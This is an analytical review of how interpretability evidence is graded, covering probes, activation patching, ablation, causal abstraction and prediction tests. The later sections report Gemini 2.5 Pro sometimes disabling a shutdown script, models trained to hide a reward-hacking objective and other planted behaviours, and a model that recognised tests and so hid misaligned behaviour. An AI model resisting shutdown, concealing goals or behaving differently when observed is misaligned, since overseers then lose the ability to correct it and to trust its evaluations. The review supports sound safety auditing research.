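Mechanistic Validity keeps a claim at its lowest tier until somebody has intervened on the model, and Joshi and colleagues put every probe on the bottom rung of Pearl's ladder. The usual reason for ranking interventions above correlations is that a model may contain information it never uses. That reason is sound, but interventions can also mislead, and some claims don't require them.

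### Information the model never uses

Some parts of a network contain information that the rest of the network cannot use. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768 for the rest of the model. The compression loses at least 2,304 dimensions, so a change along a lost direction cannot affect the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a lost direction can still track which of two names comes first in a sentence. A probe could read the order of the names from that direction, even though patching it has no effect.

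Features from sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied these autoencoders to models that had learned nothing. They used several models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models. For each size, they compared the trained model with the same model before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar average and spread. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

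They trained autoencoders on each version and sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A separate language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and was then tested on whether it could use the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones. In the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control stayed near chance. The trained and random scores differed more in the smallest models.

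A random network can do this well because it still turns each word into its own pattern of activity, which an autoencoder can pick out. One feature from a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The describing model mislabelled it as responding to nouns about "possessing or having authority over something".

Heap and colleagues leave open that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models. They also measured how wide a range of words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range, while in random models they still responded to only one word or a few. So a better observational measure separated the trained models from the random ones.

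A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They compared normal autoencoders with restricted versions, in which they held some parts at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones. When a few features had to predict a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. In an intervention test, which measured how precisely editing features could change the model's behaviour, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the normal ones 0.72.

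The mildest restriction left the features only partly random. Each feature's direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length could be learned. Even so, a good editing score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, because the causal test distinguished the two kinds of autoencoder no better than the correlational tests did.

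### Patching a path the model does not use

Makelov and colleagues found that a patch can change a model's answer through a path that the model does not normally use. Suppose, for example, that one part of a model computes two numbers, *a* and *b*. The value of *a* depends on the prompt, but no later part of the model uses it. The value of *b* is 0 on every normal prompt, but any other value would change the model's answer. One prompt gives (*a*, *b*) = (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). A different part of the model tells the two prompts apart.

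If a researcher copies both numbers from the first run into the second, only *a* changes and the answer stays the same. This correctly suggests that the part does not matter. Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The two activations have the values 1/√2 and −1/√2 along v, so the patch adds the difference, √2, times v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second number is now 1, a value it never takes on a real prompt, and the answer changes. The prompts differ along the diagonal direction only because of *a*, and that direction affects the output only because of *b*, so patching either number alone would not have changed the answer.

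The real case comes from the indirect-object task. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small signal where the repeated name appears, and the name-mover heads in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Kevin Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues searched this MLP and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. They then removed from each direction the part that has no effect on the next step of the computation.

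| What they patched | Average fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% |

A fall of 100% means the model no longer prefers the right name on average. The 46.7% fall from patching the MLP direction is not enough by itself to count as a discovery, because patching the whole MLP, which includes that direction, slightly helped the model give the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself also eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same test, so the problem lies with this patch and not with patching in general.

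Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used to explain the illusion. The network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides accept that the third number carries the signal. Patching that number from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Without the part of that direction that the output weights ignore, the output rises only to 1.8, a fifth of the original change. The test would therefore reject a direction that both sides accept as genuine.

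Wu, Geiger and colleagues also point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so a part that shifts the logit difference by half matters even if patching it alone rarely changes the answer.

The reply shows that the test alone is not conclusive, but it does not refute the result for the whole MLP. Two directions in the MLP that both carry the signal and normally cancel out could explain that result. Makelov and colleagues consider this implausible because, they argue, such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating parts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, think the two sides wanted different things from an explanation.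 A direction that works is enough for controlling the model, whatever path its effect takes, but the claim that the model itself uses the direction needs more support, and the evidence here is against it.

### One circuit, many scores

The indirect-object circuit is also the best-known example of a score that depends on the details of the ablation. Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside their 26 heads with averages and got a score of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the measurement with other reasonable choices and got scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a score above 100% means that it favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

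Ablating the connections between components rather than the components themselves raised the score substantially. Replacing activations with values from another prompt instead of an average lowered it, as did ablating at every word position instead of only at those outside the circuit. When the researchers ablated connections at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues call this concerning because that version best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the circuit.

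The score also depends on whether the researcher averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100%. But if the researcher calculates a percentage for each prompt and then averages them, the result is (75% + 200%) ÷ 2 = 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and the second gives their circuit a much higher score. The percentages also vary widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands, so the average can be near 100% even if the circuit does not behave like the model on many prompts.

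Miller and colleagues argue that no one kind of ablation is simply correct, because the choice partly defines the task. They show this on tiny models whose programs they know exactly. In one model, a connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information and the model fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on such models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the answer key was based on the same kind of ablation as the search.

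Results from 2026 support this view. Under He and colleagues' swapping test, three heads are enough for the indirect-object task in the same model. An author can honestly report 87% by naming the ablation alongside it, but "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour" goes beyond what was measured.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Two interventions can also give conflicting results because they test different things. Causal tracing is meant to find where a model stores a fact. The researcher adds noise to the subject of a sentence, such as "The Space Needle" in "The Space Needle is in the city of", until the model no longer predicts the right answer. Here the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and checks which layers bring the right answer back. ROME, a method for rewriting single facts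 in a model's weights, used such results to choose which layer to edit.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues checked whether this choice makes sense for individual facts. For 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J already got right, they compared the tracing result at a layer with the success of an edit at that layer. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

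Average edit success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mostly the contrast between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less, 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

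Researchers often support a claim that a layer stores a fact by editing that layer and showing that the model's answer changes. If the edit would have worked at nearly any layer, its success is almost no evidence of where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues still think causal tracing shows where a fact's information travels during a run, which is a different question from where an edit would best override it.

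Later in 2023, Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation by showing that a ROME-style edit has roughly the same effect as a patch along a single direction. Such an edit can therefore work through a dormant path, even if the layer didn't store the fact beforehand.

### When the model makes up for the damage

Ablation can also miss a part that matters. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for an ablated one. In its simplest example, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 as long as x = u, and equals u otherwise. With an input of 5, the output is normally 5 + 0 = 5. If the researcher sets x to zero, the output is 0 + 5 = 5, so the ablation has no effect even though x normally supplies the whole output.

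A second formula, f = −x, gives the same null result for a different reason. A later part of the model cancels whatever x contributes, so the output is 0 with or without the ablation. Ablating x alone therefore cannot distinguish an essential x that has a backup from an x that never reaches the output. McGrath and colleagues report that both formulas describe real language models surprisingly well, and the backup name movers in GPT-2 Small are a known example of the first. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (September 2026) makes a broader claim in its title.

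Self-repair biases ablation towards underestimating a component's effect, so it is a serious reason to doubt a null result but not a finding of great damage. GRADE raters reason the same way when a flaw in a trial would have worked against the observed result, as in the malaria trials.

### Perfect scores for rival explanations

Causal abstraction looks like the most demanding kind of intervention, because the network has to respond the way an entire algorithm predicts. Checking this requires an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use a linear map, which amounts to choosing directions in activation space.

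Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves the task. Passing the check is then no evidence that the network uses a particular algorithm. The two main assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

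Roughly, the proof works because a complicated enough map can do the algorithm's computation itself. If a layer's activations identify the input, the map can recover the input and compute the algorithm's variable from it, so the variable appears to have been found in the network. When a researcher changes that variable, the map can convert the new value into activations that produce the output the algorithm would give.

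Sutter and colleagues tested whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, which the proof does not show. They used the indirect-object task, Pythia models and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the network matched the algorithm's predictions on 100% of fresh examples, even when its weights were random. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible enough map scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

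With linear maps, by contrast, accuracy rose as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks have non-linear representations. Using linear maps is therefore a reasonable working rule but not a safe one, since researchers who search mostly with linear maps will mostly find linear variables.

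Researchers had the same argument about probes years earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes, and Sutter and colleagues note that the field never agreed on how powerful a probe should be. Interventions have the same problem, because researchers still have to decide how flexible the search may be.

Even with simple maps, several explanations can pass the same test. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 places that passed every intervention,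 including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in these experiments had exactly one. XOR on two inputs has only four cases, which may be why so many explanations fit. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four tasks. The researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

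Nobody can list every circuit in a large language model, so we don't know how large the problem is there. But a perfect score under intervention does not show that an explanation is the only one. Authors whose claims require a unique explanation have to argue for uniqueness separately, and Lin and Liu's list of assumptions is meant for that purpose.

### When a correlation is enough

Some claims are only about detection. Google has put probes into the versions of Gemini that the public uses, to catch people who want help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development. A probe reads activations the model computes anyway, so it adds very little computation. The best probes did about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

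The probe's error rates are direct evidence for the claim that it separates harmful requests from harmless ones. An ablation would show whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads, but that result would not change the number of attacks the probe misses. Similarly, GRADE raters accept the study of injuries after colonoscopy even though it has no control group, because a comparison would have added nothing.

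Correlational evidence also varies in quality. Kramár and colleagues measured how often probes raised false alarms on four kinds of harmless traffic and how often they missed five kinds of attack, including long documents, conversations with several turns and known tricks for evading safeguards. None of the test prompts appeared in training, and every test set differed in kind from the training data. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over a whole document can hide a single harmful passage. A new design largely solved this by using the highest-scoring words instead of the average. The probes still failed to stop many attackers who adapted to them.

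The rate of false alarms matters because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of other requests. In a million requests, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Kramár and colleagues therefore weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. They also passed uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

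Knowing what the model uses might still help a monitor's developers. If a probe detects a by-product of harmful requests that the model doesn't use, an attacker may be able to remove the by-product and still get the harmful answer. Developers can check for this by attacking the probe, which tests the claim more directly than an ablation would.

Mechanistic Validity would keep this probe at tier 1, "proposed", because nobody has shown that ablating its direction changes the model's behaviour. That would be a strange label for a detector that has measured error rates and already runs in a public product. The scheme covers claims that a component implements a computation, so claims about detection need a separate scale.

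### An order that evidence can lose

For claims about mechanisms, it still makes sense to rank interventions first, provided that the ranking is only a default. GRADE treats study design this way. A trial starts with a high grade but loses it if the trial is poor. A grader of interpretability claims could likewise start an intervention above a probe, then lower the intervention's grade for any fault that would have produced the same result if the claim were false.

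Under such a rule, the patch in the residual stream would keep its advantage, but the patch in GPT-2's MLP would lose it, because patching the whole MLP had no similar effect. A non-linear alignment would count for almost nothing until the same kind of map, fitted to an untrained network, had scored clearly lower. A successful edit would support a claim about where a fact is stored only if edits elsewhere had failed.

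Mechanistic Validity already contains part of this rule, since an ablation has to beat a random control before a claim reaches tier 2. But the required control uses random components of the trained model, not a model with random weights. An author could therefore meet the conditions for tier 2 without checking whether the method gives the same answer for a network that has learned nothing. A probe that passes this check can be better evidence than a patch that hasn't been tested this way.

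## Should successful prediction be the top tier?

Researchers who rank types of evidence usually put prediction above intervention. Anyone can adjust an explanation until it fits existing results, but its predictions about a new test may turn out wrong. However, interpretability researchers use "prediction" for at least four kinds of test, and in some of them the prediction is unlikely to fail.

### Four kinds of prediction

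The least demanding kind of prediction is about a feature's label. A researcher describes a sparse autoencoder feature, perhaps as "legal language", and checks whether the description predicts which new texts activate it. Joshi and colleagues class this as evidence of association, and features from random networks can also pass such tests.

Researchers can also use an account of a circuit to predict the effect of an untried intervention. In causal abstraction, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of activation swaps after which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm would give. The score means little if the map between the network and the algorithm is allowed to be too flexible, since non-linear maps reached 100% on random networks.

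A different test is to study a model on ordinary inputs and then predict its behaviour on unfamiliar ones. For safety, the most useful predictions are of failures in use that nobody has seen yet. A study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues came close to this. According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), Gurnee's team inspected a model's attention patterns on a counting task and used them to construct a "visual illusion" that would make the model fail in a specific way.

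The top tier of Mechanistic Validity requires a new numerical prediction that researchers stated before confirming it. Any of the four kinds of prediction could qualify, including a prediction of how often a feature will activate. Graders must also rule out alternative explanations, but this is a separate criterion, so a rival explanation could make the same prediction. The top tier of TRUST is closer to practical use, because Sanchez and Yu require that the action a method suggests bring a confirmed benefit, such as better health outcomes. Neither scheme specifically requires researchers to predict a failure.

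### The network that adds on a circle

The usual example of a fully validated claim is about a network that does addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer the rest too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

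On their account, the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. It represents a number a by the sine and cosine of wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113 and k sets the frequency of the wave. It then combines the two inputs with standard identities such as

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).

Finally, it scores each answer c by cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single wave barely separates neighbouring answers. For 100 + 20 and k = 14, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer, 8, scores 0.71. The network uses five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 7 would score 5 and 8 about −2.

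A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Nanda and colleagues also found that deleting any of the five frequencies from the output seriously worsened performance, while deleting everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions in the last hidden layer that carry the five sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

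These interventions are strong evidence, because few other accounts would lead anyone to expect a network to improve after losing most of its frequencies. Mechanistic Validity cites weaker evidence for the top tier. It counts the periodic rise and fall of the network's confidence as the new prediction, but Nanda and colleagues present periodicity as a surprising pattern that suggested their account. Its test of the claim's limits, multiplication, is also weak. The network's input consists of two numbers and an equals sign, so nobody can ask it to multiply, and the test had only one possible result.

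Nanda and colleagues also used their account to study training. They measured how well earlier versions of the network performed with only the five frequencies, and with those frequencies removed. The adding circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. Performance then improved suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution. This explains the jump in hindsight, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to measure. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would happen.

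Later researchers did make new predictions about grokking. Barez and colleagues describe work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that weight decay affects differently. From this they predicted, and then observed, "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalise after further training on too little data, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises late and only in part. Liu and colleagues could produce or prevent grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, and also found it outside arithmetic tasks. These are better examples of risky prediction than the periodic confidence. But they support a theory of training that could be right even if the trigonometric account of this network were wrong.

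The claim about the network remains narrow. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other prime numbers and other numbers of layers, but they warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use many more circuits. Extending the idea to other kinds of arithmetic also proved difficult. Chan and Nanda also co-wrote the matrix account of the permutation network, which uses the same principle, since a rotation is a matrix and multiplying two rotations adds their angles. Two rival accounts of that network soon appeared.

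### Predicting the behaviour but not the mechanism

A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs can even come from a part of a model that works against the predicted behaviour. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested, with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, or had unequal numbers. A model could therefore classify them all correctly by counting the parentheses or by checking the nesting. The researchers tested which rule each model had learned with strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but are not nested.

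On ordinary strings, some attention heads tracked the places where a string broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually followed that rule on the new strings. Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with one type of head became worse at applying the rule, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Models with the other type became better at it. The presence of those heads had predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads interfered with it. They may have developed as a by-product of learning the rule, or they may have malfunctioned on the new strings.

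On ordinary strings, the ablations lowered accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and their effect there correlated only weakly (0.24) with their effect on the new strings. A researcher who had tested only ordinary strings might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

Li and colleagues' result shows that a successful prediction is not enough on its own to place a claim about a mechanism in the top tier. They argue that predicting behaviour is still a worthwhile goal in itself, and someone choosing between models may not care which part of a model applies the rule.

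Causal evidence can still make predictions more reliable. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict when a language model's answer would be correct. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two amounts. They first found the activations that carry the key step of the solution on familiar prompts. To test an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira instead of dollars, they copied the corresponding activations from it into runs on familiar prompts and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. If it did, the model was probably using the same solution on the unfamiliar prompt, and its answer to that prompt was probably right.

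Across five tasks, this method improved on earlier ones by an average of 13.84% on unfamiliar inputs in AUC-ROC, which measures how reliably a method ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It requires knowing at least part of how the model solves the task beforehand. The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues predicted differences between models, while Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers. A pattern may predict behaviour without causing it, and features that do cause it may remain informative for longer when the inputs change.

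### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticized researchers for relying too much on intuition and too little on falsifiable hypotheses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that claims should also be reproducible and predictive. They want claims to be falsifiable so that researchers can use them to fix faults, reproducible so that researchers can trust them to reveal bad reasoning behind a good answer, and predictive so that researchers can find failures before users do.

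They illustrate this with an invented case of translation from English to Spanish. "The doctor lost a stethoscope" doesn't give the doctor's gender, but the Spanish sentence needs one, and the model chooses the masculine "el doctor". Suppose one neuron controls the choice, and in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Repeating the test on similar sentences can't distinguish these two readings, because they differ only in what they predict for new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

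This is a good reason to rank some predictions above replication, but only if the competing accounts predict different results. For the coset interventions on the permutation network, they predicted the same results. The top tier should therefore require a comparison with what the best rival account would have predicted.

Lee and colleagues also judge four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
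|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which predict through concepts chosen by experts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No family of methods meets all three standards. But the paper gives no rule for assigning these marks, and the "no" for prediction from attention patterns is hard to reconcile with the parentheses experiment. Whether a claim is predictive seems to depend more on the claim and the test than on the family of methods that produced it.

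### Searching for a planted objective

Another approach is to test methods on models for which somebody knows the answer. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training rewarded it and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is a severe test, because the teams had to come up with the right hypothesis themselves. But it covered only one model with one objective, and researchers who have learned the answer can't repeat it.

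AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent so that researchers can run the game many times. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour.

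| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models that was easy to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points for models with the stronger training against confession. One reason is that the agent didn't always turn useful evidence into a useful guess. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions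 about puzzles and code.

Researchers can use results like these to decide which tools are worth using on which kinds of model, but can infer much less from them about whether a particular finding is true. If only one guess matched in each successful run, fewer than 6% of the individual guesses were right even with the best tool. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure how often the agent would falsely report one in a model that had none. A claim that a new model has a secret objective would need its own evidence, however well the tool did on the benchmark.

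Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took three tools that had worked in such games and tested them on behaviours nobody had planted (*Would this change your answer?*, August 2026). They had an AI agent look for odd responses to real users' requests and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, a model said in 26 of 30 responses that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returned values from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

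Another AI model then read each conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better when it could use sparse autoencoders or either of two tools that describe activations in words. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the cause in 0.6% of cases.

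Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often leaves unusual concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt already, among many other things. In their test, the predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Steering and patching, which the test therefore excluded, might have done better.

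They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved, but a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so accurate prediction did not depend on special access to the model's internals.

### Is success on a task enough?

Nanda has since moved away from seeking the kind of complete explanation that made the addition network famous. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda and others at Google DeepMind, says that near-complete explanations of large models still look far out of reach. The team now judges progress by "proxy tasks", which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for the goal of making advanced AI safe. A proxy is good if success on it would convince researchers that they had come closer to that goal.

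Their reason is partly their own experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 making the autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately and learned little about whether the features were useful. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on a few of these features would cope better with unfamiliar data. The prediction was mostly false. They also found that simple methods can be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. They read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

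The team still allows understanding as a goal. When a project aims to explain something, they accept a falsifiable prediction as the proxy task. This position is close to that of Lee and colleagues, except that the team would also accept a method that works without a full explanation.

Critics reply that a method can succeed on a proxy task for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team itself gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only to explicit statements such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly sympathetic review, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable as people optimise for it. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is harsher and wants researchers to choose between understanding the machine and improving the metric. Joshi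 and colleagues think causal analysis complements the pragmatic approach because it can help researchers identify when success on a proxy should carry over to other situations.

The DeepMind team's main success story shows why that matters. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. This showed that the 0% could not be trusted, but it is less clear whether 8% is a fair estimate of how the model behaves outside tests. It may be if the direction represented only awareness of being tested, but if it also represented some of the model's caution, subtracting it would have produced misbehaviour that real users would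 never see. The test results would be the same in both cases, so relying on the 8% figure requires separate evidence of what the direction represents.

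## How should several imperfect methods add up to one grade?

Evidence for a claim about a model usually comes in pieces, such as a probe, two ablations and a prediction that came true. A grader needs a rule for combining them into one grade. In Mechanistic Validity, the weakest kind of evidence caps the grade. GRADE raters start from a level and move it up or down. Clinical geneticists give each piece of evidence a weight and add the weights.

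### The weakest link

Mechanistic Validity sets a ceiling for each of its five kinds of validity, and a claim can rise no higher than the lowest ceiling:

highest possible tier = min(construct, measurement, internal, external and interpretive ceilings).

For example, a claim with excellent causal evidence but unreliable measurement stays at tier 1. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, this stops researchers from reaching the top tier by accumulating one type of evidence. *Design Principles* also rejects any single score, because two circuits with equal scores can have very different gaps.

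The cap makes sense for measurement, because if an ablation score changes from one run to the next, every result that depends on it is in doubt. It makes less sense for a gap that leaves the other evidence intact. For example, the claim that a component matters for its own task is no weaker if nobody has checked whether ablating it harms unrelated tasks.

Requiring a claim to meet every condition of a tier also makes the rule very strict, so it can hold back many true claims as well as nearly all false ones. Suppose the results of the five tests that tier 3 adds are independent. A true claim with a 90% chance of passing each test will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A false claim with a 30% chance on each test will pass all five about once in 400 tries (0.3⁵).

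GRADE raters can let a very large effect make up for a weak study design, but they must judge for themselves whether two flaws are the same flaw.

### Adding up evidence about a gene

When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient's gene, it has to decide whether the variant causes disease. If it decides wrongly, a healthy person may have needless preventive surgery, or a patient may miss a treatment that would have worked. In 2015 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP) published joint guidelines for this decision. The guidelines sort evidence, such as laboratory tests of the protein or the variant's frequency in the population, into four main strengths: supporting, moderate, strong and very strong. They list 18 combinations of evidence that classify a variant as pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic,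 likely benign or benign. Other variants remain "of uncertain significance".

In 2018, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, in *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, asked whether these combinations agree with the laws of probability. In their model, each item of evidence multiplies the odds that the variant is pathogenic. Two years later, Garrett, Durkie and colleagues (2020), in *Combining evidence for and against pathogenicity for variants in cancer susceptibility genes*, turned the factors into points for British and Irish laboratories:

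| Strength | Multiplies the odds by | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2.08 | 1 |
| Moderate | 4.33 | 2 |
| Strong | 18.7 | 4 |
| Very strong | 350 | 8 |

Each factor is the square of the one above it, so two supporting items are worth one moderate item. Evidence that the variant is harmless divides the odds instead. If the factors multiply to F, then

probability afterwards = F × prior ÷ ((F − 1) × prior + 1).

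Tavtigian and colleagues used a prior of 10%, which suits a laboratory that finds about ten variants in a set of relevant genes and expects one of them to be the cause. With that prior, one strong and one moderate item of evidence together give F = 81 and a probability of 90%, which is the threshold for "likely pathogenic", while "pathogenic" requires 99%.

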